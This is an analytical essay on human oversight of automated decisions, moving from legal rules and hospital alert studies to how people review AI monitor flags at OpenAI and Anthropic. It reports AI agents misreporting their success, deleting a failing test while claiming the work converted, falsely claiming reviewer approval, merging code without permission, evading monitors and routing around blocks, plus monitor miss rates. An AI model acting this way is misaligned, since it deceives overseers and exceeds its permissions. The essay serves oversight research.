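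Screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. This held even for the highest scores, where they needed a supervisor's approval to close a case without an investigation. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they had not simply ignored it.

This is the best field evidence that reviewers can protect people from an algorithm's mistakes. Unlike the doctors in experiments with planted errors, the screeners were doing their ordinary work and did not know that anyone would study these cases. But they may not have realized that the scores were wrong. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so a truly low-risk family may have looked low-risk to them whatever the score was. They also followed some of the wrong scores. The result suggests that having independent information matters more than distrusting the tool,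 and a reviewer who sees only the score would not have that information.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. An agency that has an official sign off on the decision can argue that the restriction does not apply. The law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 "has a big hole" for tools like RisCanvi, because prison staff consider the score but don't have to follow it.

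The EU Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

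The court considered what people do with a score rather than who formally decides, which is the right thing to examine when checking for rubber-stamping. But it did not say how often a decider must follow a score before the rule applies. The acceptance rate alone would be a poor test, because a judge like the one in Dane County can frequently agree with scores without using them. Police and prisons mostly fall under a separate directive with similar wording, so the ruling's effect on VioGén and RisCanvi is less certain.

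The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in policing, criminal justice and public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

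Article 14 was due to apply to these uses from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed December 2, 2027 as the new date.

Lawyers may still disagree about which tools the Act covers. Castillo Ocaranza describes RisCanvi as high-risk under the Act. Martínez Garay and colleagues think that neither RisCanvi nor the current VioGén counts as AI, because neither learns after its release. Their reading seems too narrow, since the Act's definition covers systems that "may" adapt and does not require them to. But the Act's preamble excludes software that only applies rules written by people. That would probably exempt a points system like Poland's from the oversight duty, even though Poland's produced the worst rubber-stamping in the record.

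Awareness of automation bias probably isn't enough either. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a course on evaluating AI output, but planted errors still misled them. AP's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide from the Dutch data protection authority, is meant to help organizations work out when a person's involvement is more than a formality. It is based partly on academic research and the experience of the authority's staff because there are few relevant court rulings.

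### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that they fail to help and also do harm. The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence mostly does not support. A government can still make a questionable tool look safe by promising that an official will check every result, and it then faces less pressure to fix the tool or prove that it works. If the tool harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official who approved the result. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

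An official's involvement can make an algorithm's score harder to challenge. AlgorithmWatch reports that inmates would find it very hard to appeal against their RisCanvi score because judges consider that the prison administration, not the algorithm, makes the decision. That view is reasonable if the validators examine each case properly, but if they don't, the score can affect an inmate's parole without anyone having to defend it.

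*El Estado algorítmico*, a study of VioGén and RisCanvi, goes further and calls the AI Act's oversight duty ineffective in practice. The acceptance rates for these two tools can't support such a firm conclusion.

One reply to Green is that many reviewers fail because of the conditions they work in. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research has focused on people's mental limitations and neglected their circumstances. Her study of the Polish job centers found that policy, organization, professional role and technology all shaped how well counselors could oversee the software. Counselors with five minutes per interview and a warning on the screen had little chance of overseeing it well. The Pennsylvania screeners had better information and caught some errors, although overruling the highest scores required more than a typed justification.

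This reply is convincing about Poland, but it doesn't account for the American judges. They had authority, legal training and freedom to disagree, yet most of those Angelova and colleagues studied made worse decisions by overruling the algorithm. Better conditions can lead people to use their own judgment, but that only helps if their judgment adds useful information to the score.

Others would keep the duty to review and check whether it works. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous and rigorous assessment of human control, and warns that oversight without such assessment could leave people worse off. Green's proposal is similar. It would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works, then obtain democratic approval before adopting the tool. The two proposals differ mainly in timing,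 because Green wants the evidence before the tool affects anyone. Early evidence would have been useful in Poland, where a pilot with a few hundred deliberately wrong profiles could have shown whether counselors corrected them.

Poland's experience gives some support to Green's preference for institutions over individual reviewers. Counselors who disliked the system left more than 99 percent of its results unchanged, while the audit office, the human rights commissioner and the Constitutional Court together got it scrapped. But parliament had passed the profiling law in 2014 without seeing the scoring rules. The ministry kept them secret until a campaign group, the Panoptykon Foundation, won access to them in court, and the government did not scrap the system until 2019.

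## Will people reviewing AI monitor flags accept or dismiss them?

Reviewers will probably dismiss flags by habit if false ones keep interrupting their work. They will probably accept flags without reading them if pausing is easy and the evidence is hard to check. There is little direct evidence. In the most relevant experiment, 1,053 people supervised a coding agent and caught only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands they saw, but no monitor had warned them about those commands.

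### How a flag reaches a person

At OpenAI, four layers of software examine a suspicious case before a person responds. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as activation probes (detectors that run on every token), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The later layers use more computing power to examine cases that the earlier ones escalate. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covered.

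OpenAI already monitored its internal coding agents and long-running sessions. That month it began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools. The rule covers every use of tools by Astra, a newer model that OpenAI thought might be capable of severe cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's safeguards by stage. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). When its own staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behavior. After release, it also has to protect against large-scale misuse. A flag may therefore reach a research team, an employee in the middle of other work or a paying customer, and a pause affects each of them differently.

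OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, its teams then have another 30 minutes to prove the flag false. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also stops the output if the system itself fails. So an agent could keep working for about an hour after the first detection, almost all of it while software investigates and people decide.

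Customers who build their own products on OpenAI's models have less say. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, tells them to stop any further actions in a flagged conversation and not to retry it automatically. The person responsible for the task should then compare what the agent did with what they wanted. The monitor checks actions after the fact, so the action that caused the flag may already be complete. Customers generally can't resume the conversation even if the flag was false. They could presumably start a new one and ask for the same thing. A simple log would then record the flag as accepted, much as the Seoul hospital's logs did when doctors re-entered an order.

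Many of Claude Code's actions never reach its monitor. Anthropic exempts file reads and edits inside the user's project because they change nothing or are easy to review later. The monitor still blocked at least one action in about 10 percent of sessions at the software company Gusto. People had to respond in fewer sessions than that, because Claude usually finds another route after a block.

### How many of the flags are true?

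Anthropic publishes error rates for Claude Code's monitor but not its precision, the share of its blocks that are correct. At those error rates, precision would be about 68 percent if one action in 100 were dangerous, but only 2 percent if one in 10,000 were.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives some evidence of how often agents misbehave. Zhang studied 8,600 real sessions for Transluce, an AI research organization. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2 percent of the sessions and severely evaded monitoring in around 2 percent. Some merged code into a project's main version without permission, and some claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work when it hadn't.

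Bad sessions, at two percent, are far more common than the disasters that companies worry about most, but bad actions may still be a small share of all actions. If each session has 100 actions for a monitor to check, and each bad session contains one bad action, then one action in 5,000 is bad. At Claude Code's error rates, about 4 percent of blocks would then be correct.

Anthropic has also published something close to a precision figure for a different system. In May and June 2026, its safety pipeline flagged some Claude Code sessions for review, and a model graded each one for harm. Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions that used the automated monitor, the share was 2.4 percent. A reviewer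 who cared only about such harm would have found about 94 percent or more of these flags false, although many of those may have marked smaller problems.

Anthropic presents the gap between 6.3 and 2.4 percent as evidence that the monitor is safer than manual approval. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak by itself because it leaves out sessions the pipeline didn't flag, and the people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

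### Approving a request and dismissing a flag

We can't use the 97 percent approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts to estimate how often people would dismiss a monitor's flags. A prompt is a request to accept the agent's proposal, and it appears whether or not anything looks wrong, while a flag is a warning against the proposal.

| | Permission prompt | Monitor flag |
|---|---|---|
| The advice | The agent wants to do this | Something looks wrong here |
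| User lets the agent continue | Follows the agent | Overrules the monitor |
| User stops the agent | Overrules the agent | Follows the monitor |

Users overrule the agent 3 percent of the time. They might overrule a monitor often or rarely, because a warning gives them a reason to look. But a person who has learned to click "approve" all day may do the same when a flag appears in a similar box, which would approve the agent's action without checking it and overrule the monitor. Claude Code could have this problem because it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, when the next prompt probably deserves more attention than usual.

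In Anthropic's earlier account of the monitor, the approval rate was 93 percent. The rise to 97 percent could mean that users had become more careless, or that Claude was proposing fewer commands worth refusing.

The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents. A plan is written in ordinary language, comes before any work has been done, and describes what users will get, which they care about. But many of these rejections are probably requests for a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that people would spot a dangerous plan.

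Many users have turned off some or all prompts instead of answering them. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Most of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Gusto adopted the automated monitor because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. Approval rates don't reflect any of this because they cover only the prompts that people still see.

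### What 1,053 testers missed

For its experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Approving the command did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its monitor, which blocked 89 percent of them.

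| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the monitor's blocks would have made almost no difference. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the monitor alone. The testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed.

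Giving people the final decision could have produced much worse results. If these testers had reviewed the monitor's 937 blocks with no more attention than they paid to ordinary prompts, they would have upheld only 137. A warning would surely have made many of them look harder. How much harder is the most important unknown about flag review, and an experiment without warnings can't measure it.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the desensitization that Ancker and colleagues looked for among doctors and mostly did not find. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked quickly from the start, which could explain part of the drop.

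It is unclear whether people would do better on their own projects. They would have something to lose, but they would also have a deadline, and nobody would be evaluating them. Anthropic also had an interest in favorable results, since it announced them together with its decision to make the monitor the default. The fairest reading is that the monitor does better than people ordinarily do when they click through actions. Anthropic has said that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to the monitor is "arguably a regression", and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

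### The Tumbler Ridge case

The Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI's abuse detection identified Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so, and banned the account. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) also reports that systems that scan for misuse detected the account. OpenAI has acknowledged all of these steps.

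The technology news site The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days and that an automated system flagged the posts and escalated them to staff. About a dozen employees reportedly discussed alerting the police, but management decided against it. A spokesperson said the activity had not shown a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

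In February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people, five of them students, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. She had opened a second ChatGPT account before the attack. Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted investigators after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

Later that month OpenAI said it had since changed its policy and would have sent the messages to the police under the new one. *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026) adds that the company promised Canada's federal government it would take further steps.

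The province sued OpenAI in a US federal court in San Francisco in September. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the lawsuit alleges OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP and the company's leaders refused. No court has tested that claim. If it is true, the leaders overruled their human advisers, but if the dozen employees who discussed the case were divided, the leaders settled a disagreement.

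In either case, staff read the flag, agreed that the account broke the rules and banned it. They then had to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company, which the flag alone could not settle. A count of accepted and dismissed flags would record this one as accepted.

### How to judge the decision

The attack doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, because the people who made it didn't know that an attack would follow. Reporters also never hear about most users who write violent scenes and hurt nobody. A fair judgment would depend on what the messages contained, how many other accounts looked just as alarming, and what the police could have done with a report.

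The biggest gap is the content of the messages. OpenAI refused to give the province the chat records, although the RCMP says that every company it asked for information has complied. In September, *Mother Jones* reported that the banned account had discussed attacking a famous, real shopping mall. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) notes that the article did not describe its sources and that OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions about it. If *Mother Jones* is right, this legitimately strengthens the case against the decision, because staff could have read the name of a real target at the time.

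A low chance of violence alone would not have justified not reporting the account to the police. Suppose OpenAI had 1,000 equally alarming accounts and one belonged to a future killer. If a report would always prevent the attack, reporting all 1,000 would be right as long as a missed attack is more than 999 times as bad as a needless report. If a report had only a one-in-five chance of preventing it, a missed attack would have to be about 5,000 times as bad. A needless report can bring armed police to the door of someone who was writing fiction, but eight deaths could still be thousands of times worse.

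OpenAI may also have used the wrong test by asking whether violence was imminent. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so staff may have been correct that it wasn't, but a threat can be worth reporting well before it is imminent. The province argues that one telephone call could have prevented the attack. It might have, depending on what the police would have found and what powers they had to act.

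The new policy deserves the same caution, because a company that rewrites its rules after a tragedy will naturally write rules that would have caught that case. To know whether the new rules are better, we would need to know how many other users the company would have reported to the police under them, and what happened to those people.

### Why older records are an imperfect guide

The Tumbler Ridge reviewers had the unusual advantage of being able to read and understand the messages. Flags on AI agents often concern technical work that the reviewer didn't do. In one session Zhang describes, an agent updating a set of software tests deleted one it couldn't fix, then reported the tests as converted, with a green check mark. Its written reasoning mentioned the deletion, but a reviewer who read only the final summary would have found nothing wrong.

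Reviewers can find it just as hard to judge the stakes. Inside Anthropic, Claude once tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of running software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. The monitor blocked the commands. A doctor who dismisses an alert has usually seen the patient, but a person reviewing this block would have had to find out whose jobs those were and whether anyone still needed them.

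AI triage helps with this problem but can make automation bias more likely. By the time a case at OpenAI reaches a person, several automated systems have examined it, and the person may be judging those systems' account of what happened instead of the behavior itself. The call screeners in Pennsylvania had heard the caller themselves, but reviewers who get both the flag and the evidence from software have no independent source to check them against.

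These decisions also come under more financial pressure than most of the older ones. A doctor who dismisses an alert saves a few seconds, and the FDA earns no profit from a drug it approves. An AI company that pauses a training run loses time against its competitors. OpenAI said its tighter security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It accepted the cost and delays in August, when it paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. But this followed a serious security incident, so it is weak evidence of how a team would handle an ambiguous flag on an ordinary day.

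Individual users have a smaller version of the same incentive. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automated monitor submit about 25 percent more code changes than those who don't. This may be because keener users are more likely to adopt it, but people whose employers count their output still have a good reason to keep the agent running.

Serious problems may also be so rare that most reviewers never see one. A doctor who overrides a few thousand alerts will probably see some patients come to harm, but someone reviewing flags for attempts by a model to escape its sandbox could work for years without seeing a real one. That reviewer would get almost no practice and no feedback on misses. The radiologists who missed 30 percent of cancers at a natural base rate knew what a cancer looked like, while this reviewer may not know what a real escape attempt looks like.

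Finally, a reviewer sees only what the monitor catches. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Claude Code's monitor by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a separate set, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. These attacks were harder to catch than normal traffic, so the miss rate in normal use may be lower. The results show that an improved monitor can miss attacks the old one caught, so a reviewer who had learned where the old monitor failed would need to learn where the new one does.

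An absence of flags is even less reliable when the monitored party can evade the monitor. After OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account, the lack of new flags on it could not show whether the user was still a risk, because the user had opened another account. An AI agent that evades monitoring, as agents did in about 2 percent of Zhang's sessions, can falsely reassure a reviewer in the same way.

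### What we would expect in practice

We can be most confident that people who approve an agent's actions one by one, with no warnings, will rubber-stamp them and miss most dangerous commands, especially after dozens of harmless ones. Anthropic's experiment measured this directly, and the behavior of Anthropic's ordinary users is consistent with the result. The miss rate will vary, and people supervising critical systems should do better than hired testers.

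People are likely to dismiss flags out of habit when a monitor interrupts their own work, most of its flags are false and one click clears them. If fewer than one flag in ten is true, we expect people to override around 90 percent of flags, as with medication alerts. We are fairly confident of this because even perfect reviewers would dismiss that many. We are much less sure how many true flags people would dismiss. The Seoul doctors dismissed about half of the true ones, and busy programmers could easily dismiss a quarter or three quarters. If users can also turn the monitor off, many will, as they already have with permission prompts.

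The opposite habit, accepting flags, should appear where flags are few, come with a persuasive written case and require proof to dismiss. OpenAI's rule for critical security alerts has all of these features except perhaps the persuasive case. If pausing causes little disruption, we expect teams to accept nearly every flag and to examine flags less closely over time. We are moderately confident in this. Polish counselors rarely changed a profile when they had to type a reason and the system logged it. Doctors abandoned a risky order much more often when an alert made it very hard to proceed, but neither group was reviewing an AI agent's work.

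An expensive pause could reverse that prediction. A team that stands to lose days of training has a strong incentive to look for proof that a flag is false, and half an hour may be enough to find an argument that seems conclusive. The team would still read flags carefully, but with a bias toward dismissing them. No published record shows how often this happens, so this is little more than an informed guess.

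Reviewers should judge flags best when they have information that the monitor lacks. Claude Code users, for example, know what they agreed to, which the monitor sometimes misjudges. So we expect them to do far better on a block that includes the question "Did you want this published?" than on a prompt that shows only a line of code. Evidence from the Pennsylvania call screeners and from the doctors who used patients' histories to sort painkiller alerts supports this prediction. The prediction should fail for long tasks that the user has stopped following.

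Company leaders who receive a few serious cases from their own safety staff are more like the FDA than like doctors, so they will probably follow most recommendations. They are most likely to overrule one when acting on it would be costly or embarrassing and they can cite a written threshold to justify refusing. After a public disaster, they will tend to act on weaker evidence for a while, as OpenAI's change of policy suggests. These last two predictions rest on one disputed case, so neither deserves much confidence.

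The same reviewers may also shift from dismissing flags to rubber-stamping them. As AI triage improves, people will see fewer flags and a larger share of them will be true, which should reduce habitual dismissal. But the false flags that survive several rounds of automated checking will be the most convincing ones, and reviewers who have repeatedly seen the system proved right will have little reason to look for them. We expect rubber-stamping to become the more common failure for internal teams with several layers of triage, while people who work with cheaper monitors continue to dismiss flags out of habit. We infer this from how radiologists and other professionals respond to generally reliable advice, but no one has yet tracked a team of flag reviewers long enough to check it.

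## How can flag review be designed so that people defer to the right degree?

The safest improvements are to remove useless flags and send the rest to people who can judge them. Making flags very hard to dismiss changes behavior more, but a hospital trial of such an alert ended early because it delayed treatment for four patients. Reviewers seem to judge better when they see the evidence behind a recommendation without the verdict and confidence score. Most of these findings come from hospitals and online experiments, so an organization should test its own reviewers by planting flags it already knows to be right or wrong.

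### Removing useless flags

A monitor should have several thresholds for flagging, because the right one depends on how harmful a missed problem or a false alarm would be. A company might set the threshold at a 1 percent chance for a leak of its source code and at 50 percent for an overwritten scratch file. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, found a similar preference among 15 clinicians they interviewed at a Boston hospital, who put up with false alarms about critical dangers but wanted fewer about minor ones.

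Hospitals can also make alerts more selective. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for a US health agency, found moderately strong evidence that improved or better targeted alerts reduce medication errors and injuries. One hospital changed its warnings about drugs that raise potassium levels to take account of the patient's latest blood tests. Warnings fell from 1,461 to 89, and the share that staff accepted rose from 24 to 88 percent.

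Even that success is hard to judge from the acceptance rate. Staff accepted about 356 of the old warnings and only 78 of the new ones, so they may have changed far fewer prescriptions. The new warnings were an improvement only if most of the earlier changes did little good.

Khan and Schnipper also asked the people who manage alerts why useless ones last so long. The hospital was reluctant to add new alerts but seldom retired old ones. Managers feared that a missed danger would lead to a safety incident or a citation from the hospital's accreditor, and getting a change through committees could take months. Each useless alert also takes very little time. Khan and Schnipper cite a health system where staff spent about 71 hours a month on 53,106 pop-ups, or roughly five seconds each.

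These were interviews with 22 people at one hospital, but we expect the same incentives at an AI company, where a missed incident is much more embarrassing than a few wasted seconds. Giving each type of flag an expiry date would help, because someone would then have to argue for keeping it.

A long run of false flags doesn't always justify retiring that type of flag. If 300 flags of one type have all been false, the chance that the next one is true could still plausibly be as high as 1 percent. If the danger is severe, that may be reason enough to keep the flag.

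The Boston hospital also tests new alerts silently, usually for a few weeks. The software records when each alert would have appeared but doesn't show it to anyone. An AI company could test a new monitor the same way, as long as someone reads a sample of the silent flags in case one marks a real problem.

### Ranking flags and choosing who reviews them

If reviewers can't get to every flag, they should start with those where checking prevents the most expected harm per minute. Suppose one flag has a 2 percent chance of marking a leak that would do 1,000 units of harm, and takes ten minutes to check. Checking it prevents 20 units on average, or 2 per minute. Another flag has a 40 percent chance of marking a mistake that would do 5 units of harm, and takes two minutes to check. Checking that one prevents 2 units on average, or 1 per minute, so reviewers should check the possible leak first.

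If flags are ranked, reviewers may never read the ones at the bottom of the list. A flag on a harmful action could end up there if an AI agent makes the action look minor, so reviewers should also check a few low-ranked flags at random.

*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles on how hospitals present medication alerts. The only change that appeared to make doctors accept more alerts was tailoring them to people's roles, mainly by sending them to a pharmacist, who could then advise the doctor. Sorting alerts by risk, labeling their severity, offering shortcuts for fixing the order and requiring a reason for an override didn't clearly raise acceptance.

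Hussain and colleagues compared acceptance rates in 22 studies that checked what happened to the prescription after the advice. Doctors accepted 39 percent of the advice from pop-ups that interrupted them and 62 percent of the advice that reached them in other ways. Only seven studies tested the other ways, and four of those used pharmacists. The alerts also covered different problems, so the gap may partly reflect better advice in the second group.

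Pharmacists can discard irrelevant alerts before they reach a doctor, which would raise doctors' acceptance rate even if their judgment stayed the same. The pharmacists would then have to handle the false alarms and could develop alert fatigue themselves. Sending flags to a specialist works best if the specialist can dismiss the false ones quickly and correctly.

The best person to ask about an AI flag depends on what is in doubt. Only the user knows whether they meant to authorize an action, but the user also wants the work finished. In serious cases, the company could ask the user whether they meant to authorize the action and let someone outside the project decide what to do. This suggestion is extrapolated from the pharmacist studies.

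### Defaults and required reasons

Some flags will wait a long time for a reviewer, so designers have to decide what happens to the flagged actions in the meantime. The system can use the cost threshold to decide which ones to hold. If it holds only the suspicious action and lets the agent continue with other work, a false flag disrupts less work, which justifies holding more actions. But a reviewer may leave a hold in place simply because it is already there.

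Designers can also require anyone who overrules a flag to give a reason. Two reviews of medical software appear to disagree about whether this works. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 162 randomized trials of software that advises clinicians. Systems that required a reason for overruling advice had about 11 times the odds of success of systems that didn't. Hussain and colleagues saw no clear gain in acceptance from requiring a reason.

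The figure of 11 is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 64. Overall, 58 percent of the systems succeeded. If requiring reasons caused the whole difference, adding that requirement to a system with a 58 percent chance of success would raise its chance to about 94 percent, with an interval from 73 to 99 percent.

The reviews also measured different things. Roshanov and colleagues counted a system as successful if it significantly improved clinicians' actions or patients' health compared with usual care. Hussain and colleagues measured how often advice led a doctor to change a prescription. A system can improve care even if doctors dismiss most of its alerts.

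More importantly, neither review isolated the effect of requiring reasons. The trials in the 2013 review randomly assigned clinicians to use a system or go without it, but the systems that required reasons may also have differed in other ways, such as having better alerts. Hussain and colleagues judged the effect by looking at a chart of acceptance rates, and many of the systems on it combined several features. They also left out hard stops, the strictest alerts.

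Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues (2018), in *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*, looked at trials that directly compared two versions of a system. Requiring clinicians to respond made almost no difference to how often they followed recommended practice. The rate changed by 0.1 percentage points in the one trial that met the strictest criteria, and fell by a median of 2 points in three others. But a response can be a single click, so these trials don't rule out a benefit from requiring written reasons.

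The best evidence for written reasons is still the antibiotic study described earlier, in which colleagues could read what the doctor wrote. Written reasons probably help most when the advice is usually right and someone will read them. Florida's strict standard for overriding juries also seems to have needed enforcement.

Someone should also be able to check the reason given for dismissing a flag. Hussain and colleagues cite a study in which doctors overrode alerts and said they would monitor the patient, but records showed monitoring in only 36 percent of those cases. A person who dismisses an AI flag because the user approved the action could link to the message in which the user did so.

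Roshanov and colleagues warn that doctors may accept advice just to avoid giving a reason for overriding it, as Polish job counselors may have done. Asking reviewers for an equally short reason whether they act on a flag or dismiss it would remove that temptation, but would add some work.

### A block that was hard to override

Penn Medicine explains that a soft stop warns the doctor and a hard stop blocks the order. Strom and colleagues tested a "nearly hard stop", which doctors could override only by a deliberately inconvenient method. It was meant to keep them from combining warfarin with an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely.

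According to Strom and Schinnar's *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011), the alert called the combination "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Doctors could bypass the alert by calling the pharmacist or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They used the pneumonia exception for only seven of the 194 alerts.

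The block worked much better than a phone warning from a pharmacist, which doctors in the control group received. Its effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the two groups still differed at the end. People may find ways around even a very strict alert as they get used to it.

Four of the 52 patients whose orders triggered alerts had treatment delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it when it was needed to prevent infection. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. None of the four was harmed. The review board ended the trial over these cases, though it had at first questioned whether it was ethical to leave the control group without the block.

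Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the block did more good than harm, because finding out would require reviewing what happened to patients who received both drugs. The hospitals kept the pharmacist calls instead of the block. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom said that hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously", in situations with no alternative. One example was prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. For an AI agent, a comparable case might be an attempt to turn off its own monitoring. The danger in the trial came from delay, so a company that uses such blocks should have someone on duty who can lift a mistaken one within minutes.

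A strong alert also does more damage if its advice is wrong. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions a hospital alert meant to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Surgical infections rose after the hospital introduced it. Something else could have caused the rise, but a high acceptance rate would not have revealed the problem.

### Should reviewers see a verdict or the evidence?

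*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports Google DeepMind's experiments on what to show people who check an AI system's work. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed.

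Across 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, and the majority vote of human raters was right 80.6 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for the raters. Letting people decide those 280 sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. The researchers chose the 62 percent cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

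Separate groups of raters then received different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how accurate individual raters were on the difficult sentences.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |

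Search results with quotations were the only help that significantly improved overall accuracy, from about 69 to 73 percent. Showing raters everything raised their accuracy more when the AI was right but lowered it more when the AI was wrong. A verdict and confidence score without the reasoning also misled raters. Showing the AI's arguments for both answers had no clear effect, perhaps because raters ignored them.

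The quotations probably helped because raters could use them even if the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. The evidence also has to be easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided.

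For a flag on an AI agent, the screen could show the user's request next to the command and the files it would change, then show the monitor's verdict after the reviewer has looked at them. The reviewer shouldn't have to ask for this information, because Van de Velde and colleagues found that clinicians followed recommended practice more often when advice appeared automatically. The median gain was 22 percentage points, although the evidence was of low certainty.

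The benefit of showing evidence may not last. By a later round of DeepMind's experiments, raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Search results and quotations no longer helped, and the full output made raters significantly less accurate.

Practice may also explain much of the gain in the study's best result. Combining the AI with raters who saw the quotations gave 91.3 percent accuracy, but the researchers compared this with unaided ratings from an earlier round. Combining the AI with practiced raters who had no help gave 90.3 percent.

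Confidence scores can help. In the 2026 trial described earlier, doctors reasoned better when they saw estimates of how accurate ChatGPT's advice was. A score is useful if it separates good advice from bad, but DeepMind's difficult sentences all had low scores, so the scores did little to help raters decide which verdicts to reject.

### Making reviewers think first

Reviewers can also record their own judgment before they see the monitor's. In experiments, incorrect advice from a supposed AI system made people less accurate, especially when they saw it before making their own judgment.

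Researchers call steps that interrupt automatic acceptance *cognitive forcing functions*. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that they reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others, and there was a trade-off between people's performance and how much they liked the system. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes similar results for asking people why an AI's suggestion might be wrong, and notes that users often found the most effective prompts frustrating.

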